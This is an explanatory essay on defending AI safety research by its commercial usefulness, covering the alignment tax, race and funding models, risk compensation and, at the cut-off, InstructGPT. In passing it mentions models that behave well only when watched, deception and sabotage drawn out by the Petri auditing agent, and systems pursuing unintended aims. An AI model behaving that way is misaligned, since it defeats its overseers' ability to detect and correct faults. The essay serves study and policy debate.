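# Justifying AI safety research by its usefulness to capability development

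## What it means to defend safety research by its usefulness

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, including harm from systems that pursue aims nobody intended. Companies, governments and charities fund it. Some supporters defend it by pointing to the accidents and disasters it could prevent, while others argue that it benefits AI development because it makes models more useful, wins customers, speeds adoption or keeps a country ahead. The second defence can persuade people who think disaster is unlikely, but critics worry that it also changes which research those people will fund.

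Both arguments can support a single grant. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, opened a fund for research on alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend, including in situations they cannot check. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that "misaligned, highly capable systems could act in ways beyond our ability to control". The paragraph before his warning gives a different reason for the funding, that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", namely a lack of trust. *Our priority research areas*, the institute's page for applicants, focuses on the danger and lists two goals: preventing AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, and designing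 systems that do not attempt such actions.

Irving's warning is a direct justification, which defends safety research by the harm it prevents, whether or not the research helps anyone build or sell AI. The line about adoption is an instrumental justification, which defends the research by its benefit to another goal, here building, selling or deploying more capable AI. One person can hold both. But only the direct justification gives a reason to fund a proposal that would make a catastrophe less likely without improving any product or reassuring any customer.

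### How developers train a language model

Much of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and depends on how developers make them. In pretraining, a model processes a huge body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and repeatedly predicts the next token. Training software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more likely. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The text came mostly from filtered web pages and books, and about a tenth of it was Python code. A pretrained model has learned a great deal, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question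 with either an answer or more questions.

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model continues to train on predicting tokens, now using examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the preference model, to give the better answer in each pair a higher score. The first model then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes the first model more likely to produce answers that score well. Developers use these same stages to make a model follow instructions and to make it refuse dangerous requests, so it is often hard to say whether a given round of training is safety work or product work.

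The terms "capability" and "alignment" are also hard to separate. Capability is how well a model performs tasks, whatever people use it for. A system that plans well towards a goal its developers never wanted is capable but misaligned, so the distinction is clear in that case. But people intend a chess program to win, so a stronger program also does more of what they intend. Askell and colleagues define an aligned AI as "helpful, honest, and harmless", and helpfulness means attempting the user's task well. They wrote roughly two hundred test comparisons on these qualities without trying to separate alignment from capability, and larger models did somewhat better on them even without any alignment interventions. On so broad a definition, the claim that alignment makes models more useful is partly true by definition. It remains arguable whether honesty, restraint and good behaviour where nobody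 can check also make models more useful.

### The alignment tax

The usual word for the cost of safety is "tax". *Alignment Tax*, by markovial and Dakara, defines it as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative, including developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. Their scale runs from no tax, where alignment does not reduce performance and so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the maximum tax, where alignment destroys all performance and the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Some researchers extend the scale below zero to a negative alignment tax, where a safety method also makes the system perform better. Many people who make instrumental arguments for safety research hope for this case.

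Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, trace the framing to a talk dated April 2020 by Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training from human feedback. They also list a 2017 page by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add. Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax. Developers and governments can pay it, out of conviction or by joint agreement, or researchers can reduce it until developers are willing to pay. Instrumental justifications belong mostly to the second response. They go further than Christiano's framing required, because they present safety research as a benefit to developers, who might be willing to pay a low tax even if it brought them no benefit.

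A year later, in a section titled "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", Askell and colleagues measured how a safety measure affected a model's capabilities. They placed a long prompt, made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, before the model's input, and tested Python coding with and without it. Small models coded worse with the prompt, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters coded noticeably better. On Lambada, a language test, the prompt slightly lowered performance at every model size. The same intervention thus produced both a tax and a bonus, depending on the model and the test. A prompt is also about the lightest safety measure there is, and Askell and colleagues caution that more intensive ones may still reduce performance.

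Recent papers have made the definition more exact. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) takes the difference between two scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the pretrained model's parameters, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ for its parameters after safety training, $D_{\text{eval}}$ for a set of general tests, and $\Phi$ for the score on them. A model whose score falls from 70 to 67 after safety training has a tax of 3, and one whose score rises from 70 to 72 has a tax of −2.

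The formula leaves out how much safety was gained for the lost points, so a method can appear to cause little loss because it barely changed the model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore sets a safety target in advance, with a test and a tolerated level for each kind of risk, and asks how much capability a model loses in reaching it. The choice of baseline matters just as much. A raw pretrained model does not reliably follow instructions, so almost any later training can make it look better at tasks. The commercially relevant comparison is with a model given all the same later training except the parts that teach it to refuse or hold back. Compared with that model, a safety method may reduce capability even when the finished assistant easily outperforms the pretrained model.

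*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. This rules out by definition a negative tax, where safety fine-tuning improves performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues from a mixed set of studies that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and stop assuming that the loss is unavoidable. Writers on international competition use the term differently. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the tax is the computing power and time that safety takes from a project in a race. Under this definition, a method that raised every test score could still carry a tax if it delayed the release by six months.

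### Side effects and counterfactuals

A capability externality is a gain in capability that safety research causes as a side effect. Someone who defends the research instrumentally will count the gain as a benefit, while someone who defends it directly may count it as a drawback, because a more capable system can do more damage. Within a few sentences, *Law Informs Code* (2022) states both that people are more likely to use a safer system if it performs better and that research that advances general capability without making AI much safer may bring very powerful AI closer in an unsafe way.

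How much such a gain matters depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference the work makes compared with what would have happened without it. *Law Informs Code* applies this test to its own proposals, which would add to capability only if other groups were not about to develop the same techniques anyway. *Project Proposal*, an online post, reports that its author avoided ambitious projects for fear of advancing capability, and that each time somebody else soon did the same project. This suggests that holding back achieved little. But the post also warns that researchers who reason this way may simply want to continue their research, and that nobody had examined the question systematically.

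The idea of weighing one kind of progress against another is older than language models. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, started from the premise that people probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, but can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines should come before engineered pathogens. Later writers broadened this to cover any kind of progress, and the EA Forum's *Differential progress* describes it as hastening progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it. The textbook AI Safety Book applies the principle to research, advising researchers to watch the capability externalities of their work and to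 speed up safety more than capability. By this standard, a safety method that also improves products is acceptable so long as it brings protection forward by more than it brings danger forward, which cannot be established just by showing that the method is useful.

### Four versions of the claim

People who defend safety research by its usefulness make at least four different claims, and each needs different facts to be true.

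The most commercial of these arguments is that safer models are better products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and models that appeal to large firms: "Businesses value trust and reliability." Kate Jensen, who runs its Americas operation, described the customer's test as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" For this argument to justify safety research, buyers must want the properties that the research produces, recognise which models have them, and pay more for those models. Ordinary product engineering must also be unable to supply the same properties as cheaply. Anthropic's sales alone don't show that these conditions hold, since, according to Kahn, its Claude models won business customers largely by outperforming rivals at tasks such as coding.

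Buyers also see only part of what safety research is for. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI, which improves average performance, with alignment, which has to limit the worst case, including how a system behaves when someone tries to make it fail. A customer may be happy with a model that is right 999 times in 1,000, but a safety researcher wants to know about the one failure.

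A different claim is that developers need safety research to have a product at all, because they cannot use powerful models they cannot steer. Rob Wiblin, interviewing the DeepMind alignment researcher Rohin Shah in 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, suggested that AI companies now needed such work "in order to make these products safe to deploy". Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, made a similar point when her company joined the British fund in February 2026, speaking in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* of keeping systems "reliable and controllable as they're deployed in more open-ended settings". The claim holds if failures of control appear early and spoil the product. If an agent ignores instructions from the start, its developer cannot sell it and will pay to fix it. But a model that behaves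 well whenever anyone is watching can be sold until it misbehaves, so commercial need gives its developer much less reason to look for the fault.

Ministers tend to prefer the claim that trust speeds adoption. In the same UK government announcement, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that trust "is one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and that alignment research "tackles this head-on". This argument works only if people avoid AI because they distrust it, rather than because of its price or because they have no use for it. They must also distrust it for reasons that alignment research addresses; a better-behaved model will do little to reassure someone who fears for their job. And trust has to depend on real safety, since otherwise an advertising campaign could produce it more cheaply. Talking about safety may even backfire. Fortune (2026) suggested that Amodei's constant warnings,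 which are part of how Anthropic reassures corporate buyers, "might be part of the problem".

The last claim is that reliable AI strengthens a country. When it launched the fund in 2025, the UK government promised that solving alignment would "maintain Britain's competitive edge as a leader in AI". A country gains an edge only if the benefits stay at home for a while, and alignment research is poorly suited to this. The fund's first grants went to projects in eight countries, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week before the launch. If several governments pay for the same openly available methods, they may all get safer systems without any of them getting ahead. The claim also assumes that the country ought to be ahead. Bostrom made that assumption explicit in 2002. He judged technologies that help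 attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, but counted it in their favour if they gave technological superiority to "countries we identify as responsible".

### The reverse claim

The opposite argument defends capability work on the ground that safety researchers need to study frontier models, the most capable ones in existence. Askell and colleagues gave a mild form of it in 2021. They wrote that researchers had once had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because general and highly capable systems "were not available for investigation", but that this excuse was gone. Their results give the argument some support. Anyone who had tested the prompt only on small models would have concluded that it damages coding. The prompt also reduced toxic replies to toxic inputs more as model size grew, with the larger reduction appearing at around 12 billion parameters.

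Anthropic's strategy rests on a stronger form of this justification. *Anthropic Thinks Its Own Success Is Key to Making AI Safe* (2026), a notice by Georgetown University's research centre CSET about a WIRED article, describes the company's philosophy as advancing cutting-edge AI while positioning itself as a leader in safety. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei had helped to discover that training with more data and computing power makes models better, and had grown concerned that this, combined with market incentives, could undermine safety. The connection to the instrumental justification is financial. Computing power on that scale is expensive, so a company that wants to study frontier models by building them needs customers. If safety work attracts customers, safety work and model development fund each other. Anthropic also hopes that rivals will copy the practices of a successful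 competitor, a strategy it calls the "race to the top".

Someone can still accept either claim without the other. A health service that only buys AI can believe that reliability speeds adoption and have no opinion on who should build the largest models. A researcher can be sure that safety work needs frontier models but expect that work never to make money.

The reverse claim, that capability development helps safety research, also holds only under certain conditions. Researchers may need a large model to study without needing anyone to build a larger one sooner, and access to another company's model may be enough for their experiment. Advancing the frontier also leaves researchers less time to learn from existing models and prepare for the next ones. Developers often reply that their rivals would have reached the same point anyway. If so, the advance did little harm, but it also helped safety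 research less than it seems, because researchers could soon have studied a rival's model, provided its owner gave them access.

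## The arguments for and against, and what simple models predict

### The case for methods that pay

If an AI company adopts a safety method that makes its models slower or less useful, it can lose customers to rivals that don't use the method, and the method then protects only the users who stay. By contrast, a developer falls behind if it leaves out a safety method that makes models better. Supporters of the instrumental justification conclude that researchers should look for safety methods that also improve models, since companies will adopt them whether or not they fear a catastrophe.

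AE Studio, a company that runs its own alignment research, wrote a version of this argument for American conservatives in 2025. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* takes RLHF as its main example and argues that the leading developers use it because they need it to compete, not necessarily because they care about alignment. It compares alignment with the F-16 fighter. Military leaders preferred heavier aircraft and thought the reformers who wanted a light, agile plane were naive, but air forces around the world later bought the F-16 because it fought well. Supporters make a similar comparison with solar power, whose price fell from about $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30.

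In both cases buyers could measure what they bought. Pilots could find out in mock combat whether a plane turned faster, and a power company can read a solar panel's output from a meter. It is much harder to find out whether a model will behave well in a situation that has never come up, so competition will do less to spread the methods that make models behave well in such situations.

The argument requires only that some safety methods improve the tradeoff between safety and performance. AE Studio says nobody claims that every safety method improves performance. With existing techniques, a developer can give up some performance for more safety, and persuasion or regulation may push it to give up more. A better technique lets it have more of both. Supporters prefer such a technique even to an equally safe one that leaves performance unchanged, because developers have to adopt a technique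 that their rivals are using to get ahead, but can ignore one that gives no advantage. Ideally, the technique would remove the danger and be so useful that nobody could build a competitive system without it.

AE Studio supports its case with ten research papers. By its own summaries, only two report gains in harmlessness, while four report better results in mathematics, planning or common-sense reasoning. Another found that averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF preserves more of its earlier abilities, which reduces the alignment tax but does not make it negative. The list gives much more support to the claim that techniques inspired by alignment can raise performance than to the claim that they make models safer.

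Competition may also lead companies to build better tools for finding misbehaviour. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) points to Petri, an AI agent that holds realistic conversations with a model and tries to draw out deception, sabotage and other faults. A second model then scores the conversations for these faults. Misalignment scores fell during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed having "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number that developers can improve step by step.

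Rinehart credits competitive pressure for the improvement, but notes that xAI was "a different story altogether". Since xAI was in the same race, pressure alone cannot explain the improvement. A good score also becomes weaker evidence about untested behaviour once developers start working to raise that score. Rinehart warns that nothing guarantees the trend will continue in much more capable models.

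Some researchers would rather avoid any safety work that also advances capability. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude much of the field. A model that confidently states falsehoods or breaks down on unusual input is both dangerous and hard to sell, so successful work on honesty and robustness makes products more valuable. Interpretability research sometimes does too. People who refuse to do any of this work give up realistic ways of reducing risk in return for a delay that may be small. Suppose that 10% more capability researchers would speed up progress by 3%, because many of them would pursue the same ideas and progress also depends on computing power. The same number of safety researchers, who are not trying to speed anything up, might add less than 1%. These figures are guesses, and an average can hide a rare project that speeds up progress far more than the rest, as critics believe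 RLHF did.

Under a more moderate rule, researchers look for safety work that affects capability as little as possible. For example, a truthful model needs accurate beliefs, appropriate confidence in them, and a habit of reporting them honestly. Accuracy is a capability, but researchers can work on confidence and honest reporting separately. People who favour this rule also distrust case-by-case judgements, because a researcher whose employer profits from capability can easily overrate the safety benefit of a project the employer likes.

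### Objections and replies

If a method improves a product, companies have a reason to develop it without help from people who worry about catastrophe, and a charity that funds it may only save them the expense. This objection is strongest against research that mainly benefits one company, such as a fix that stops its chatbot from producing racist text. It is weaker against a theory that applies to many kinds of AI system. Every developer would benefit from the theory whether or not it had paid, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to fund it. Companies may also reach a method years later than an outside group would have. AE Studio's appeal for public money makes more sense for neglected ideas that no single company could profit from.

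Other critics worry that useful safety research brings dangerous capability closer. Companies that can make an AI system do what people want will release products sooner and build better tools for their own engineers. An obedient coding assistant will help its users write software for an unsafe successor, and a truthful model will answer questions from the people building that successor. Tools that reveal how a model works also help developers improve it. On this view, no technical advance is safe in itself because its effect depends on who receives it and how they use it, so researchers need to consider the companies and governments around them as well as the models.

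By the same reasoning, acceleration may not always be harmful. If very capable AI arrived late, after companies had built up a huge stock of computing power, it could use all of that power at once and improve abruptly. If it arrived earlier, people might have more time to adjust.

Safety research can also cause harm by making a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the public to accept. Suppose a developer will release a system once the chance of disaster is below 5%, while the public, who would bear most of the loss, would accept only 0.1%. Research that reduces the chance from 8% to 4% leads the developer to release the system, so the public's risk from it rises from zero to 4%. Research that reduced the chance below 0.1% would be a clear benefit, and so would the reduction from 8% to 4% if the developer would have released the system anyway.

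In *the special case fallacy*, AI researcher Leo Gao argues against a related claim, that capability work is good for safety because safety is a special case of capability. Going to the moon is a special case of getting away from the earth, and a ladder gets people further from the earth, but that is no reason to build ladders to reach the moon. Gao adds that the two aims often conflict in practice. Training a neural network to withstand deliberate attacks generally makes it less capable, because improving the average case and improving the worst case compete for the same resources. Gao suggests that one reason is superposition, in which networks store more concepts than they have separate room for by letting their internal patterns overlap. This gives a network more effective capacity, but it also makes concepts interfere with one another, which an attacker can exploit.

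One reader replied to Gao that alignment research should currently look far more like capability research than it does. Another reply is that unreliability keeps companies from using AI in many settings, so some protection against bad failures is profitable. But a company will stop paying for it once failures are rare enough to satisfy customers.

Even a method that improves both safety and performance may leave safe AI harder to build than dangerous AI. People use "alignment tax" to mean the average amount by which alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI. They also use it to mean how much harder it is to build the easiest safe system that could transform society than the easiest dangerous one. Some use it for the expected extra difficulty of building a transformative system that must be safe, compared with one that may be safe or dangerous.

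The average tax can be negative even when the safe system remains harder to build than the dangerous one. Suppose the dangerous system takes 100 units of effort and the safe one 150, and alignment researchers find a technique that saves 20 units on both. Their work has made AI easier to build, so the average tax is negative. But the safe system still takes 50 units more (130 against 80), so a developer indifferent between the two will still build the dangerous one, and sooner than before.

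Supporters accept this point and say they want only techniques that help the safe system alone. If a technique reduced the safe system's cost from 150 to 90 and did nothing for the dangerous one, the safe system would become the cheaper choice. It is hard to find a technique that clearly works this way. Developers who use RLHF can reward helpful answers and leave out any preference for harmless ones. An agent that thinks through the likely results of an action before taking it will do its tasks better. Its developers can also have it check for ethical problems, but that takes a little extra time and they can likewise leave it out.

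An argument from usefulness also works only while the research remains useful. A company that pays for safety research because it improves products can cut the budget when the improvements end, or when ordinary engineering can provide them more cheaply. Supporters can answer that the funding leaves behind trained researchers, tools and teams that managers find hard to disband, and that these may still be there when the dangers grow. They can also argue from the beginning that the research is worth funding because it reduces the risk of harm, but how much this helps depends on how much the company cares about harm it would not have to pay for.

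### A simple funding rule

Suppose that a company funds a project when

$$v + \lambda s \ge c$$

Here $v$ is the project's value to the company, $s$ is the value of the risk it removes for everyone, $\lambda$ is the share of $s$ that the company counts, and $c$ is the cost. $\lambda$ is 0 for a company that ignores the public's safety and 1 for a company that values it as highly as its own income. In the invented projects below, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 5.

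| Project | $v$ | $s$ | Score ($v + 0.1s$) | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 20 | 6 | Yes |
| C | 0 | 40 | 4 | No |
| B, after its private value falls | 2 | 20 | 4 | No |

The company would fund A even if it cared nothing about risk, because A's private value of 8 is more than the cost. It rejects C, which would remove four times as much risk as A. B needs both justifications, since neither its private value of 4 nor the 2 that the company counts for safety would cover the cost alone. When B's private value falls to 2, the company cuts the project, although it would remove as much risk as before.

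An outside funder who wants to reduce risk should give nothing to A. The company will do that work anyway, so a grant would make no difference, however good the research is. C's private value is only 1 below its cost. If the company will pay the other 4, a grant of 1 secures 40 units of risk reduction, and even a funder who has to pay the whole cost gets 8 units for each unit of money. B needs no help at first, but the funder should monitor it, because a grant of 1 would keep it going after its private value falls.

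The funder could also try to change the company's calculation. A liability law that raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.125 would get C funded. So would a commercial use for C worth 1 to the company, and finding such uses is what people who argue instrumentally do best. But C would then be as exposed as B, because the company could drop it if that use disappeared. AE Studio also wants AI agents to do alignment research on a large scale, and thinks this worthwhile even if only about 1% of their output is useful. In the example, automation that reduced the cost of each project from 5 to 4 would get all of them funded.

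An outside funder cannot observe $v$ or $\lambda$. A company that wants a subsidy has a reason to understate what a project is worth to it, and may present a capability improvement as progress on safety, a practice called safetywashing. AE Studio's other proposals are open to this problem. It suggests computing credits, grants and preference in public contracts for firms that adopt the best alignment methods. It also suggests that computing centres on federal land reserve some capacity for "capability-friendly alignment R&D", a condition that would admit A and B but exclude C. A funder who accepted the reasoning above would instead look for evidence that the company would not do the work without funding.

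The rule assumes that companies choose the safety measures that reduce the most risk for what they give up. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, finds that a similar assumption suits some situations and not others. When a regulator or the public is applying the pressure, a company may adopt a burdensome measure that outsiders recognise and ignore a less burdensome one that would remove more risk. Redwood Research also argues that capability research increases how much usefulness a developer will give up for safety. If each further gain in usefulness is worth less than the one before, a developer with a better model loses less by giving up some usefulness. But this depends on how good its rivals' models are.

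### How competition changes the choice

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety reduces the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it. The firms believe that reaching AGI first is enormously valuable and that doom is possible.

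The main result is that competition makes the race more dangerous. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more from AGI than it gains.

A toy version, much simpler than the economists' own model, shows how this can happen. Each of $n$ firms has one unit of resources, and firm $i$ spends a part $x_i$ on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total speed, $X$. If it wins, the chance of doom is $x_i$. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and doom costs every firm 1. Firm $i$ can therefore expect

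$$\frac{x_i}{X}(1-x_i) - \sum_j \frac{x_j}{X}\,x_j$$

The first term is its chance of a safe win, and the second is the chance of doom, whoever wins. When every firm makes its best reply to the others, they all choose

$$x = \frac{n-1}{3n-1}$$

With two firms, each spends 20% of its resources on speed, the chance of doom is 20%, and each expects to gain 0.2. With three firms, the chance of doom is 25% and each firm's expected gain is zero. With five, the chance of doom is 29% and each firm expects to lose 0.14. Even then, no firm will leave, because the other four would race on with a 27% chance of doom, and the firm that left would bear that risk with no chance of the prize. As Dziuda told the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), firms go on racing "because other firms are racing".

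A credible promise can improve matters. In the two-firm case, suppose one firm binds itself to spend only 10% on speed. Its rival can then win at a lower speed, so its best reply is to cut its own share from 20% to about 15%. The chance of doom falls to about 13%. Both firms gain, with expected value rising from 0.20 to 0.22 for the cautious firm and to 0.38 for its rival. The promise has to bind because, against a rival at 15%, the cautious firm would do best by going back up to about 18%.

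Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda draw a similar conclusion from the full model, in which a company that convincingly commits itself to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. This gives some support to Anthropic's hope that rivals will follow a safer company, even if they don't admire or copy its methods. It also gives AI companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to cut corners. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also reduce the risk of doom, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore increase that risk when there are few firms.

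The model assumes that every unit spent on safety reduces speed, so it leaves out methods that improve both, which the instrumental justification relies on. It therefore cannot be used to determine whether such methods exist or how fast they would spread. It applies only to safety work that slows a company down, and it predicts that each company will do less of this work as the number of competitors grows. In terms of the funding rule, a more crowded race raises $c$ for any project that takes people and computing power away from the next AI model.

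Firms in a race neglect safety for more than one reason. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into the discounting of the future, the harm that each firm's risk does to others, and the contest for the prize. A policy that made firms pay for the harm they cause would address the second pressure, but firms would still compete for the prize.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also assume that firms decide only once, whereas real companies watch each other and adjust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each permanently stop development. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a limited level of technology, because beyond a certain point a firm that stops can count on its rival to stop as well. Both may race until disaster strikes if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped,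 or thinks it too likely that the other never will. A promise of caution is therefore of little use unless rivals can check it.

Safety research enters the picture directly in a second model. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, suppose that it advances a threshold below which AI carries no risk of disaster. Firms can develop capability at any speed from 0 to 1, and the threshold moves at a fixed speed $g$ in between. Let $a$ be the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If they keep level with the threshold instead, profits grow at only $ga$, so they give up growth of $(1-g)a$. In the simplest case, where racing ahead of the threshold brings a constant rate of disaster $h$, two firms that start level with it do better by keeping to it together than by racing together if

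$$h \ge (1-g)\,a$$

Suppose that racing makes profits grow by 10% a year. If safety research advances at half the top speed of capability, the firms prefer joint restraint once the rate of disaster reaches 5% a year. If safety research advances at 80% of that speed, they prefer it once the rate reaches 2%. In this example, faster safety research lets firms grow faster without danger, so they give up less profit by restraining themselves. This is an instrumental reason to fund safety research even if it never improves an AI model.

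Two firms can both prefer joint restraint and still race, because each expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research narrows the conditions under which racing sustains itself but never eliminates them. If the risk is low enough, the firms can remain stuck in a race even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms keep their newest systems secret for a while, since a firm can then build a longer lead before its rival responds.

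### When safety advances lead to more risk

A safety breakthrough can also change how much risk a developer chooses to take. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer systems. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Information Hazards in AI Races*, describe the underlying choice between putting resources into performance, which raises the chance of winning, and putting them into safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use the same choice to study how the price of computing power affects what competitors spend on safety.

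Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the problem with a story. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government. Several years later, the systems in use are as dangerous as ever. The discovery made any given level of performance safer, but companies used it to pursue higher performance at the old level of risk. Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers who feel safer in their seatbelts may drive a little faster, which usually cancels only part of the benefit. Competition between AI companies strengthens this response, which in the model can cancel the benefit completely.

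The outcome depends on how much performance companies are holding back. If they are already near the limit of what they can build at a reasonable cost, they cannot easily turn extra safety into extra performance, so the advance reduces risk. If they are holding back out of caution, they have room to speed up, which can offset the safety gain. Oddly, the model therefore implies that a modest safety advance helps most when companies care least about safety, and may do nothing when they care somewhat. Large advances reduce risk in either case, because they take companies to the limit. In some versions of the model an advance raises the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions behind this result too restrictive to be likely in practice.

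The basic model also assumes that a safety advance does not change the limit on performance, but a method with a negative alignment tax might raise it. If the method makes more capable systems possible, companies near the limit can take more risk. Modeling Cooperation expects them to take some of that additional risk, though less than companies that had been holding back. The capability gain that attracts developers to such a method would therefore also weaken the protection it gives.

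Risk compensation does not need a rival. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation*, considers a single laboratory that chooses a level of capability $C$ after other people have done an amount of safety work $S$. In the simplest version the chance of survival is $e^{-C/S}$, so capability lowers it and safety work raises it. If everyone survives, the outcome is worth $C + k$ to the laboratory, where $k$ measures how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The laboratory maximises

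$$(C + k)\,e^{-C/S}$$

and its best choice is $C = S - k$, or no AI at all if $S$ is smaller than $k$. If $k$ is zero, it raises capability exactly in step with safety, and the chance of survival stays at about 37% however much safety work anyone does. If $k$ is positive, as Trammell thinks more typical, more safety work makes survival less likely. The table shows the case where $k$ is 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 1.

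| Safety work ($S$) | Capability, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability, limit of 1 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 1 | 90% |

Trammell explains this by comparing safety work to a cut in the price of capability. Safety work lets the laboratory have more capability for the same risk, and people tend to buy more of something when it becomes cheaper. Aircraft followed the pattern in the right-hand columns. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements persuaded people to fly, which increased the number of deaths. Later ones made each flight much safer, because there was little more to gain from flying recklessly.

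In the columns without a limit, the laboratory does better with every increase in safety work. By its own valuation, its expected gain rises from 1 to about 1.2, 1.9 and 4.1, even as survival becomes less likely. Such a laboratory would happily pay for the research and honestly call it useful. A funder who cared about survival would be wrong to take this enthusiasm as a sign that the research was making people safer. In the funding rule, $s$ has to measure the risk that remains after the company has responded, and it could even be negative for a project with a high $v$.

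These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Trammell chose the survival formula for simplicity and does not claim to know whether the effect is large or small for AI. The evidence from other fields is mixed. An influential 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely offset the car safety improvements of the time by driving more dangerously. Research on NASCAR racing, where a little more speed can win a race, also found a strong effect, but many later studies of other activities found little or none. Compensation also takes time, so safety work may do good for years before developers respond.

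One reader of Trammell's essay doubted that AI companies were holding back much. If they are building and releasing systems about as fast as they can, they have little restraint to relax, so safety work straightforwardly reduces risk. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but expected more once AI offered enormous benefits along with large and obvious dangers. The reader also argued that much safety research helps companies form a common view of the risks, which makes it less likely that the one company that sees no danger will press ahead alone.

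Trammell's model and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* make opposite predictions about safety research partly because they make different assumptions about what it achieves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that it creates a region where AI is completely safe, so firms can stop there. In Trammell's model, every increase in capability brings some danger, and safety work only makes disaster less likely. Research that told companies where the danger begins would fit the first assumption, while a training method that made failures half as common would fit the second. A funder worried that developers would respond to such a method by raising capability could also support something to prevent that, such as a legal limit, or tests that show a developer its systems are riskier than it thinks.

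## Experiments on whether safer training makes models more capable

The alignment tax is an assumption in the models of competition, but researchers can also measure it by training a model to behave better and then testing its other abilities. The results range from clear gains to the loss of half a model's reasoning score. Supporters of the instrumental justification have relied heavily on a few of the results that show gains.

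### InstructGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but often failed to do what people asked. Given a question about a piece of code, it might write four multiple-choice answers and pick none of them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by having about 40 contractors write good answers to some prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and rank the model's answers to others. The researchers used the written answers for supervised fine-tuning and the rankings to train a preference model, which they called a reward model, for RLHF. They trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters this way and called them InstructGPT.

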